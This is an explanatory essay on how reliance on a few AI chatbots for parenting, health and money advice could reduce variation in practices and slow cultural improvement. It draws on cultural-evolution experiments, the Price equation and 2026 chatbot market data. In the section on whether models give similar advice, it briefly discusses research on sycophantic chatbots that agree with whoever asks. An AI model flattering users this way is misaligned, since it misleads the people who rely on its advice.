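# Loss of variation when many people defer to the same few AI models

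## What is the worry about many people taking advice from a few AI models?

People now ask AI chatbots how to raise their children, what to do with their money and whether to see a doctor, and a few companies supply the models that answer. Researchers who study how culture changes have raised a concern about this that applies even if no single answer is bad. Ways of doing things improve partly because people try different approaches and others copy what works. If everyone takes the same advice, there are fewer approaches to compare and copy, and a mistake in the advice may be hard to spot.

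Suppose, for example, that a mother in Hanoi and a father in Auckland ask the same chatbot what to do about a one-year-old who will not settle. Their grandparents would have asked relatives and neighbours and heard very different things. Customs still differed widely between 2006 and 2008, when Mindell, Sadeh and colleagues surveyed the parents of 29,287 children up to three years old in 17 countries and regions, mostly online, for *Cross-cultural differences in infant and toddler sleep* (2010). In New Zealand, 5.8% of the children shared a bed with their parents, compared with 83.2% in Vietnam. The average bedtime was 19:27 in New Zealand and 22:17 in Hong Kong. According to *Parental behaviors and sleep outcomes in infants and toddlers*, a companion paper on the same families, 57% of children in the predominantly Caucasian countries fell asleep alone in their own bed, compared with 4% in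 the predominantly Asian ones.

Chatbots played no part in those figures, but parents now use AI for advice, at least in the United States. *AI and Parenting* (Lurie Children's, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 parents for a children's hospital in Chicago. Of these, 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, and advice on behaviour was among the most common uses, at 43%.

### How practices improve, and where AI comes in

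A *practice* is a way of doing something that people can copy from one another, such as how to lay a baby down to sleep or how to save for old age. *Variation* means differences in practice between people or groups at one time. *Cultural selection* is the spread of some practices in place of others, because the people or groups that use them do better or because others copy them more. Much of it happens through *payoff-biased copying*, which means copying those who visibly do better. For example, a tired parent might ask a well-rested neighbour what she does at bedtime and copy it, even if neither of them knows why it works.

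*Deference* is following advice because of its source, without checking the reasons for it. People have always deferred to advisers such as grandmothers and priests, but there were many of these advisers, and they disagreed with one another. A *shared adviser*, by contrast, is one AI model, or several that give similar answers, consulted by a large part of a population.

The models are *large language models*, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then tune using people's ratings. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on such a model. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, explain that this training steers models towards what is common, because prediction favours likely continuations over rare ones and the training text over-represents dominant languages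 and cultures. Millions of users then receive text from the same source.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) set out the usual framework for this worry in *Machine culture*. They divide cultural evolution into variation, transmission (passing information from one person to another) and selection, and argue that AI acts on all three.

AI can also add variation, as it did in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that no human expected. The quality of professional play had barely risen since 1950, but it jumped after the match. Players copied the program, but they also began to find moves unlike AlphaGo's and unlike anything in the earlier human game. However, a game of Go has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself in days. Advice on raising a child can't be tested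 that way, because a childhood has no agreed score and can't be repeated.

Language models transmit knowledge by storing it, as books do, and by teaching it. They can keep knowledge from dying out, including languages with few speakers left, but Brinkmann and colleagues warn that they poorly represent communities that left little text to train on. Recommender systems already select much of what people see, while people select among models and rate their answers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI systems which create, spread and select cultural material may favour material that AI systems handle easily. Similarly, on a small scale, when a parent asks a chatbot about bedtime instead of asking a neighbour, the model's training determines which practice gets passed on, and the neighbour's results no longer affect the choice.

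### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the worry runs like this:

1. Many people take advice from few models.
2. Those models give similar advice.
3. People follow the advice, so their practices converge.
4. Cultural selection needs differences to choose among, so improvement slows.
5. The models share errors, and with nobody doing otherwise the errors go unseen.

Two separate harms could follow when many people take advice from a few AI models. The first is that improvement could slow, even if the advice contained no errors. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* that reliance on generative AI reduces the variation between people, which slows the build-up of skill across generations. The second is that a shared error could go unnoticed, even in a practice that nobody was about to improve. Each step in the reasoning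 behind these worries could fail, and each is a matter of degree.

The worry assumes that many people take advice from a few models. This is false if people spread their questions over many different models or keep asking each other. When Brinkmann and colleagues wrote, the range of models was growing fast thanks to open-source software, but they thought regulation and market power might still leave "a small number of monolithic models". Counting chatbot users could also understate the concentration. A Salon article (2025) on parents and ChatGPT raised the concern that paid sleep consultants might use it too, in which case families who never open a chatbot would still get its advice.

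The premise of **similar advice** fails if the models fit their answers to the person or the place. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reviews studies in which models fell back on Western norms and practices even when the question specified a non-Western setting, but *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) cites work that had some success in shifting a model's cultural leaning by putting the question in another language. Flattery may also preserve differences. Stanford University (2026) describes research on sycophantic advice, which leans towards agreeing with whoever asks. A sycophantic chatbot would tell the mother in Hanoi and the father in Auckland that each was right, and leave both customs in place. That is a poor way to advise anyone, but it would not make them alike. Brinkmann and colleagues also worry about this opposite outcome, a "Tower of Babel"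 in which personalised models confirm everyone in their own view until people no longer share a picture of the world.

**Many people say they follow AI advice.** *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom talked for twenty minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of this group said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that some of the higher figure reflects how readily people say yes, or how easy the suggestions were. People can also follow advice without simply deferring to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. In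 a Lurie Children's survey of parents, 31% had at some point followed AI over their own instincts, but half said they always double-check its parenting advice and only 9% said they never do. Checking with a second chatbot is of little use, though, if it gives similar answers. People can also follow the same advice without converging if the advice is loose enough, as "Keep to a regular bedtime" is compatible with both 19:27 and 22:17.

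**Improvement slows.** This step assumes that the old differences were useful, which is doubtful for infant sleep. Parents can hardly tell whether bedtime affected how a neighbour's child turned out. They do not even agree on what a good result is. In the survey by Mindell and colleagues, the share of parents who thought their child had a sleep problem ranged from 10.1% in Vietnam to 75.9% in China. In *Troubled sleep* (2014), the evolutionary biologist Haig examined the same figures and found no simple ranking. Bed-sharing is common in Japan, China and Taiwan, but parents report few problems in Japan and many in China and Taiwan. If nobody can rank customs, they may coexist for generations without the better one spreading, and then little is lost, as far as selection goes, when they merge. The assumption also fails if improvement comes from another source, such as medical trials or AI systems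 that find new practices themselves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) cautions that human culture may take up such discoveries only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, depending on how hard a strategy is to find and to pass on.

**Errors go unseen.** This happens only if the models are wrong in the same places and too few people do otherwise to form a *comparison group*, meaning people who did not follow the advice and whose results show what it changed. If a third of parents ignore chatbots, they form a comparison group, but someone still has to look at their results. The harm must also be slow or spread thin. Harm from dangerous advice about a feverish baby is visible within hours, even if every family follows the same advice, whereas harm from advice that makes children sleep slightly worse at fifteen is not. Researchers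 can also create a comparison group by assigning different families to different practices, but they have to suspect a problem first.

### Sameness of wording, of ideas and of practice

Writers on this subject often speak of *homogenisation*, a fall in the differences between people's outputs or choices, measured across a group. This can mean sameness of wording, as when two parents describe bedtime in the same phrases; sameness of ideas, as when both believe that a baby should learn to settle itself; or sameness of practice, as when both put the baby down awake in its own room at seven and close the door. The five premises are about sameness of practice.

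None of the three guarantees the others. Most parents in the survey by Mindell and colleagues reported a bedtime routine on most nights, but "bedtime routine" covered both children who slept alone in a cot and children who slept in their parents' bed. Conversely, a chatbot can recommend the same method to a thousand families in different words each time.

Most of the evidence concerns texts and ideas, not what people do. The review by Sourati and colleagues sorts the field into diversity of language, perspective and reasoning, and has no heading for behaviour. In one experiment it describes, Indian participants who wrote about subjects such as food with a language model's help produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer references to local ritual. That is a loss of variation in writing, but it doesn't establish whether the participants changed how they cooked.

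A second distinction is between variation among individuals and variation among groups. In the sleep survey, country accounted for about 30% of the variation in children's bedtimes and 2% of the variation in daytime sleep, so most of the variation was between families in the same country. A shared adviser could remove one kind of variation and leave the other. If each country had its own chatbot, families within Vietnam might become more alike while Vietnam and New Zealand remained different. If the whole world used one chatbot, national averages might converge while families still differed according to their children's temperaments and their own working hours. A study that measures homogenisation within a single country will miss the loss of variation between countries.

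Differences between groups last because of *group boundaries*, meaning anything that makes people copy their own group more than they copy outsiders, such as language or distance. A chatbot that answers in every language reaches people across both. In Zhong and colleagues' model, the ways of using AI that preserve variation can prevail only when boundaries between groups are strong.

### The opposite hope

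Good practices spread slowly through custom. Bad habits spread with them, and what a person learns depends on whom they happen to know. A shared AI adviser that is right more often than custom could bring good practices to everyone within a few years, including people who could never pay for a professional.

The best support for this hope so far comes from saving for old age. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study by Choukhmane, Akuzawa, Lin and de Silva, who had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice. They gave these requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, and turned the answers into decisions from age 22 to 90. Most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than a million dollars. According to Stanford GSB, de Silva's business school, around 40% of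 the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 saved. The advice varied slightly, since requests from people who knew little about finance led to about 4% less wealth at 60 than requests from those who knew more.

The simulated savers did everything the models recommended, which real savers will not do, and the benchmark was standard economic theory rather than how actual retirements went. Even so, for someone with no savings, advice to put money aside and spread it over a broad fund is very likely better than what they were doing. The hope is well founded where the right answer is known and much the same for everyone. That seems less true of infant sleep. *A Systematic Review on Cross-Cultural Comparative Studies of Sleep in Young Populations* found that whether a child falls asleep alone was associated with how long and how well it slept in Europe, North America and Australasia,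 but not in Asia.

When many people use the same adviser, its mistakes also spread as fast as its good advice. The same financial advice adjusted poorly when a simulated person's income suddenly changed, and it had retired people draw down their savings too slowly. The researchers could see these faults because they had a theory to compare the advice with. A retired couple living more frugally than they need to could compare themselves only with other retired couples, who might have asked the same chatbot.

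## Why does cultural selection need different practices to compare?

A formula from evolutionary biology, published by George Price in 1970 and since adopted by researchers on culture, shows why selection needs differences. It splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

### The selection term of the Price equation

The part that comes from selection is:

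change in the average = cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, for example a score for how well a community's practice works, and *w* is the practice's success. In Nettle (2020), *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, success is the number of learners a person influences, so an excellent practice that nobody copies has a success of zero. The covariance, cov(*w*, *z*), measures whether success and score vary together. It is calculated by multiplying each community's difference from the average success by its difference from the average score, then averaging the results. It is positive if people copy high-scoring practices more than low-scoring ones. Dividing by average success, *w̄*, removes the effect of the overall amount of copying.

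If everyone has the same practice, every score equals the average, so every distance from the average is zero and the covariance is zero too. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, which measures how steeply success rises with the trait. If the variance is zero, the covariance is zero however steep the slope is.

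Now take four communities of equal size whose practices score 2, 4, 6 and 8. People copy each practice in proportion to its score, so success and score are the same number. The average score is 5, and the four scores differ from it by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Dividing by the average success, also 5, gives a gain of 1 in the average score.

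| Round of copying | Share of people using practice 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 | Average score | Variance | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% / 20% / 30% / 40% | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3% / 13% / 30% / 53% | 6.67 | 2.76 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1% / 8% / 27% / 64% | 7.08 | 1.87 | 0.26 |

Suppose instead that all four communities consult a shared adviser at the start, and it recommends the practice scoring 6. The average jumps to 6 at once and stays there. The communities that copy one another match that average after one round and exceed it from the second round on, because the practice scoring 8 is still in use and people can see that it does better. With the shared adviser, no community uses that practice any more, and the one that used to is worse off.

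Communities can still have good reason to take advice. If the adviser recommended the practice scoring 8, following the advice would beat copying outright. If it recommended a new practice scoring 7.5, communities that copied each other would need five rounds to overtake those that followed the advice. Five rounds might take a few weeks for a way of baking bread, but they would take more than a century for a way of raising children, where a round is something like a generation. Few parents would turn down better advice today for the sake of people living that far in the future.

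The example leaves out new invention. Someone in the uniform population might come up with a practice scoring 7, and if others noticed and copied it, selection would start again. Uniformity therefore stops selection only until somebody deviates, although people who defer to their adviser will deviate less often. The example also leaves out copying errors. These usually make a practice worse, but occasionally a learner outdoes the teacher, and Henrich's 2004 model of how skills accumulate depends on those lucky cases. Finally, the example keeps the scores fixed, when in reality they can change. A way of farming that does badly in wet decades may do best in dry ones, and a population that has forgotten it can't go back to it. Selection itself causes some of this loss, since after three rounds in the example only 1% of people still use the practice that scored 2.

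More basically, selection is only one of two terms in the full Price equation. The other, transmission, covers changes that occur as a practice passes from one person to another. When the four communities switch to the recommended practice, their scores change by 4, 2, 0 and −2. The average gain of 1 comes entirely from transmission, not selection. Nettle shows how easily observers can confuse the two. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. Songs became simpler when learners preferred teachers with simple songs, which is selection. They also became simpler when learners chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details, and even when learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, because forgetting outweighed the preference.

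Culture can improve without selection. An adviser that got better every year could keep improving everyone's practice, even if its users all followed the same practice at any given time. The Price equation can't rule this out because, as Gardner stresses, it follows from definitions and predicts nothing by itself. It does show that when people all do the same thing, differences in their results no longer determine which practice spreads. Any further improvement then depends on someone deviating or on someone improving the advice.

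### When does separation help?

In the example, people only choose among finished practices, but many real practices build on earlier ones. Derex and Boyd (2016) studied this kind of practice with a computer game in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible and could lead to another new ingredient. There were two such paths, A and B. After the third discovery on either path (A3 or B3), players could go further only by combining A3 with B3.

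In 12 of the groups, everyone saw the remedies and scores of all five other members after each attempt. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts, then took turns visiting other pairs for three attempts at a time. Half of the fully connected groups discovered A3 and a third discovered B3, but none discovered both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups discovered both and then combined them.

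The fully connected groups failed because their members were good at copying. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. Everyone therefore followed whoever was ahead, and once they were some way along one path, switching to the other would have lowered their scores for a while. These groups stopped finding better remedies after 35 attempts on average. They had been ahead until then, so a game stopped halfway would have made full connection look better.

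Separation did not always produce differences. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they visited each other. Families in three distant towns who ask the same chatbot could likewise adopt the same practices and have nothing to combine.

The game favoured separation in some ways. Derex and Boyd designed it so that progress required both paths, and copying was so easy that small groups didn't lose knowledge, which they might in real life. Players also saw their scores within seconds, so the result from this puzzle isn't direct evidence about practices with slow consequences.

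An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the most rewarding point on a map, and varied who could see whose results. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even though the researchers had chosen a map with features thought to favour slower networks. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. On the map, a player could reach any point in a single move, so one lucky guess could free a group stuck on a mediocre point. In the remedy game, no single guess could replace the earlier discoveries.

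Whether slower or faster networks do better also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 problem solvers working on the same difficult problem. Slower networks did better when solvers looked at three others and copied the best performer, but faster networks did better when they copied the most common solution among the three. Copying the most common solution gave better results on this problem than copying the best performer in every network. Barkoczi and Galesic think the players in the map experiment were doing something like copying the most common solution, because they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. Payoff-biased copying, in which people copy the best performer, is thus the kind that benefits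 from separation, and it is also the kind that uses up variation fastest.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups whose networks spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial. In a model from *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks did better than dense ones when people mostly copied one another, but worse when they mostly worked out new solutions together. Groups could also get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. A well-connected population can therefore do well if its members contribute ideas of their own before they copy.

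Separating people into groups helps most when they have to build a good solution in steps and tend to follow whoever is ahead. The groups also need time to diverge, and they need to meet again afterwards. If a problem has one best answer that people can reach by small improvements, separation only delays them. Too much separation is always harmful, because small isolated groups forget things and receive few ideas from outside. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found in *Divide and conquer* that knowledge accumulated most at intermediate levels of fragmentation. Hunter-gatherers may live near that level. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all.

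People who share an AI adviser resemble the fully connected groups, but they converge on what the adviser recommends, whether or not that has worked best. The players in those groups could all see the scores, so they at least converged on the best remedy anyone had found so far. However, a model trained on texts from many traditions might combine two discoveries that no single community had brought together, as the visits between pairs did in the game.

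### Can understanding replace comparison?

Comparing practices matters less when people understand why their practices work. A parent who knew exactly what makes babies wake could work out a good routine without looking at what the neighbours do. Many cultural evolution researchers doubt that people understand their practices this well, and the main test case is now an experiment with a wheel.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by critics in Lyon, describes the experiment, which Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They took part in 14 chains of five, with each person representing one generation. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous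 person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Scores on a ten-question test of how the wheel worked stayed at about four and a half.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, but the theories changed what people tried. Students who inherited the idea that the weights should be close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then did worse on questions about the wheel's centre of mass, which also affects its speed. The idea was correct but incomplete, and it narrowed their search. A chatbot's explanation of why babies wake could similarly narrow what parents try, although nobody in this experiment used AI.

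The Lyon team objected that every question in the test of understanding offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong, so people who guessed would do worse than with two options. The team built its own wheel, wrote new tests without that answer, and found that understanding did improve along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Speeds rose again. The participants' written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of the theories, which suggests that the test measured the wrong thing.

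The evidence therefore supports the gain in speed well, but not the claim that understanding played no part in it. The weaker claim that people can improve things they only partly understand still seems right. *Cultural evolution* (2021) reports similar evidence from a study of bow-making among the Hadza, who live by foraging. Understanding helps when conditions change. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, someone who knows why a technique works can adapt it when the usual materials run out, while someone who only copied it may not be able to. An adviser that gives correct reasons could therefore make up for some of the lost variation.

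The wheel experiment also shows that improvement doesn't always require differences between people. Students in one chain couldn't see another chain's wheels. The variation came from successive attempts, which the students could compare because each result arrived almost immediately. Parents and savers wait decades for their results, so other people's practices are the only alternatives whose results they can see in time.

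### Mill, Hayek and competing traditions

The idea that societies learn from their differences is much older than the Price equation. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that, because people are fallible, societies should have "different experiments of living", so that others can see in practice what each way of life is worth. He thought custom deserved some respect as a record of what experience had taught people. But he also thought that their experience might have been too narrow, that they might have misread it, or that their conclusions might not suit someone with a different character.

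Mill credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths" and feared that Europe was losing them. He complained that people now "read the same things, listen to the same things", and blamed education, easier travel and the growth of trade. He held up China as a warning, believing it had stopped improving once it had made its people alike. This was poor history, since China had produced major inventions under a common written language and a largely uniform system of examinations. China's example also shows that a society can share a great deal and still vary in the ways that matter. Mill valued individuality for its own sake as well, so he would have objected to uniform advice even if it had not slowed progress.

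In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979), Friedrich Hayek argued that many rules of conduct survive because the groups that followed them prospered and displaced or absorbed others. Nobody had to design the rules, and the people who kept them often couldn't say what they were for. He had already explained in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) why this process requires variation. People can break a voluntary rule and see what happens, and different groups can keep somewhat different rules, so the more effective ones have a chance to spread. A law, by contrast, changes for everyone at the same time. A new version of a popular chatbot can likewise change, within days, the advice that millions of people receive.

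Hayek gave little evidence that particular rules had spread in this way. The economist Viktor Vanberg pointed out in 1986 that Hayek had also failed to explain why individuals would follow a rule that helped their group but put them at a disadvantage. Suppose a fishing village agrees to throw back young fish. The village benefits, but any villager who cheats keeps more fish than the others. Cheating would then spread as villagers copied the most successful fisherman, even if villages with the rule did better than villages without it.

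Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) that villages can stay different even when people move between them, if newcomers tend to adopt whatever the majority does. Punishing people who break local rules has a similar effect. Selection can then act on the differences between villages. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes several ways this happens. Groups with better institutions may win wars, survive hard times, attract migrants or have more children, and other groups may copy them.

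The Price equation can represent this too, because its covariance splits into a part between groups and a part within them, as Gardner explains. For the fishing rule, the part within villages is negative, because cheats do better, and the part between villages is positive. If every village followed the same advice on fishing, the part between villages would fall to zero, but any cheating within villages would continue to spread.

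### Is selection between groups too slow to matter?

The main objection is that selection between groups may be too weak and slow to explain much. To address this, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated its speed in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), using anthropologists' reports on warfare and the break-up of groups in New Guinea. Between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region. Their members often scattered and joined other groups rather than dying. The researchers calculated that, at these rates, a single practice that benefited groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals.

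Selection through the dying out of groups might be fast enough to help explain the rise of large states over several thousand years, but it is far too slow to affect anything a parent or a government would worry about today. If differences between groups were useful only because some groups die out, losing those differences through reliance on a shared adviser would do almost no harm within anyone's lifetime.

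Other critics reject the theory more broadly. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that groups don't make copies of themselves as genes do. He thought that calling one society's conquest of another "selection" adds little to ordinary history. Supporters answer that selection needs only lasting differences that affect which practices spread, and that culture has plenty of these. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighbouring countries accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers to a survey of values and beliefs, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. Selection between groups therefore has cultural differences to act on, but these figures don't show that it has had much effect.

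In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson modelled people who sometimes copy successful neighbours in other groups. They found that copying could spread a beneficial rule much faster than group extinction could, as long as the rule could sustain itself once most people in a group followed it, for instance because they punished cheats. This is a mathematical result, and measuring how often it happens in real societies is much harder.

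The dispute is mainly about rules like the one on young fish, which help the group but disadvantage the person who follows them. It matters less for practices like a bedtime routine that works, which benefits the family that uses it and so can spread from one family to the next without competition between groups.

Copying between groups is faster than extinction and depends even more on visible differences. One village can destroy another without anyone comparing their customs, but a village will copy its neighbour's fishing rule only if the rule differs from its own and people can see that it leads to bigger catches.

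## How many people take advice from how few models?

By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive, up from 900 million in February, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini chatbot passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two totals can't simply be added, because many people use both chatbots and one total is weekly while the other is monthly. Both also include people who only wanted a poem or code. Each is therefore an upper limit on how many people ask that chatbot for advice, and a much looser one on how many follow it.

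### How concentrated is the supply?

Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, tracks the prompts that Americans send to seven chatbots. ChatGPT's share of these prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, according to Keys (2026) in *Comscore*. Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%, and Claude's rose from 2% to 11%. The figures come from a panel of between 500,000 and one million people who agreed to take part, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*.

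Economists summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 when one company has the whole market and 0.1 when ten companies have equal shares. It equals the chance that two prompts picked at random went to the same company. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index.

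| US measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, January 2026 | 70% | 17% | 2% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Desktop visitors, March 2026 | 62% | 20% | 5% | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Prompts, June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% | 0.36 | 2.8 |

The index for prompts is approximate because about a tenth of them went to four smaller chatbots whose shares Keys doesn't give, but no way of dividing that tenth would change the index by more than 0.01. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18. This market is far above that threshold, but its concentration is falling quickly. If two American parents had each sent a question in January, the chance that both went to the same company was slightly over a half, and by June it had fallen to slightly over a third.

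Other estimates of ChatGPT's share differ. Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, put it at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Comscore found that ChatGPT still had 70% of prompts at about that time. The difference may be because ChatGPT's users asked more questions each. Both companies found that ChatGPT has lost share and Gemini has gained some. In Apptopia's figures, though, Gemini's rise from 14.7% to 25.2% is less than half the size of ChatGPT's loss.

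A market with several companies adds little variety for a person who uses only one of them. Comscore (2026) counted 44.4 million Americans who visited a major chatbot on a desktop computer in March 2026. Its separate totals for the seven chatbots add up to 54.6 million. The extra 10.2 million are repeat counts of people who visited more than one. If each of those people visited exactly two, they would make up 23% of all visitors, and if some visited more, the share would be smaller. At least 77% therefore used a single chatbot on their desktop that month, though some may have used another on their phone.

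Concentration by company also predates chatbots. Google handles roughly nine in ten web searches worldwide, which alone gives an index above 0.8. But a page of search results lists sites by many different authors, and two parents who type the same words can click on different ones, whereas a chatbot gives each of them a single answer. Conversely, if several companies' models gave the same answers, people would in effect share one adviser, so the index doesn't measure how many different opinions people receive.

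All these shares are for the United States. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where people use chatbots from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. More models may therefore be in use worldwide than in any one country, which would preserve some variation between countries even if variation within them fell.

### The same models under other names

Market shares also leave out people who use a model without opening its maker's chatbot. Companies can pay to connect their own software to a model, so that a bank's or clinic's assistant sends each question to OpenAI or Google and shows the reply under its own name. The World Health Organization did this in 2024 with S.A.R.A.H., a health assistant based on ChatGPT. Google's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute through such connections, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according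 to Rijo. Much of that traffic is probably code and office work, and Google doesn't publish how much of it is advice.

Microsoft's Copilot had 5 million US desktop visitors in March, which made it the third most visited chatbot. Microsoft launched it on OpenAI's models but has since added others. Counting all of Copilot's visitors as OpenAI's would raise the March index from 0.43 to 0.55, equivalent to fewer than two companies of equal size.

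Google's search engine may be a bigger omission. It displays "AI Overviews", summaries written by a Google model, above the usual list of sites. Guaglione reports that these appeared on 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT receives about one search-like query for every five that Google receives. These figures suggest that Google shows about two AI summaries for each search-like question to ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it applies a desktop figure to all searches and because, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out, OpenAI didn't explain how it made the comparison. Even so, AI Overviews may be the most widely read source of AI advice, although their readers didn't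 choose to consult an AI.

Most people also use whichever model is free. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, roughly one in twelve of its users. People with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite since October, after Google withdrew two other models from them, so they all ask the same model.

### How much of this use is advice?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI with the Harvard economist David Deming, is the most detailed account of what people ask. They used software to classify users' messages and, according to Tech Digest, analysed 1.5 million conversations. Looking for information accounted for 24% of use in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Looking for information, practical guidance and writing together made up 77%.

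Graphite's *Five Percent* notes that a separate classification by purpose counted 52% of prompts as "asking", rather than getting a task done or expressing something. That is an upper limit on the share seeking advice, because it includes requests for plain facts. Practical guidance is a closer measure and made up about 29% of messages, but more than a third of that was tutoring or teaching. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up about 6% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection about 2%.

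These small percentages still represent a lot of questions. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so 2% would be about 360 million. Many people can also ask about a topic that accounts for few messages, since most people need medical or financial advice only occasionally. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week, about a quarter of ChatGPT's users, asked it about health or wellness. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) also puts the number of people who ask chatbots for health advice in the hundreds of millions.

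About half of adults in the United States and Britain also report using AI for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the simulated savers described earlier. ChatGPT was the model people used most for this, both in those surveys and in the researchers' own. But such surveys could count both someone who once asked what an index fund is and someone who let a chatbot plan their retirement.

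### Who asks, and whom else do they ask?

Many people don't use chatbots at all. In June 2026, 35% of American desktop users and 29% of mobile users visited an AI assistant, according to Keys, up from 25% and 12% in January 2025. Use also depends heavily on age. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 58% of American adults under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. Both shares have probably grown since, but if the gap is still this wide, older people could serve as a comparison group for studying practices that all ages share, such as diet. They would be less useful for studying how people raise infants, because nearly all new parents are in the age groups that use chatbots most.

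ChatGPT's audience is growing outside rich countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global, and that people use the chatbot more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it.

Chatbots have not replaced search so far. Graphite found no downward trend in visits to search engines, and Google reported its strongest growth in search queries for five years in October 2026, according to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. People therefore seem to be asking more questions overall. But a Google search is a less independent check than it was, now that an AI summary often appears first.

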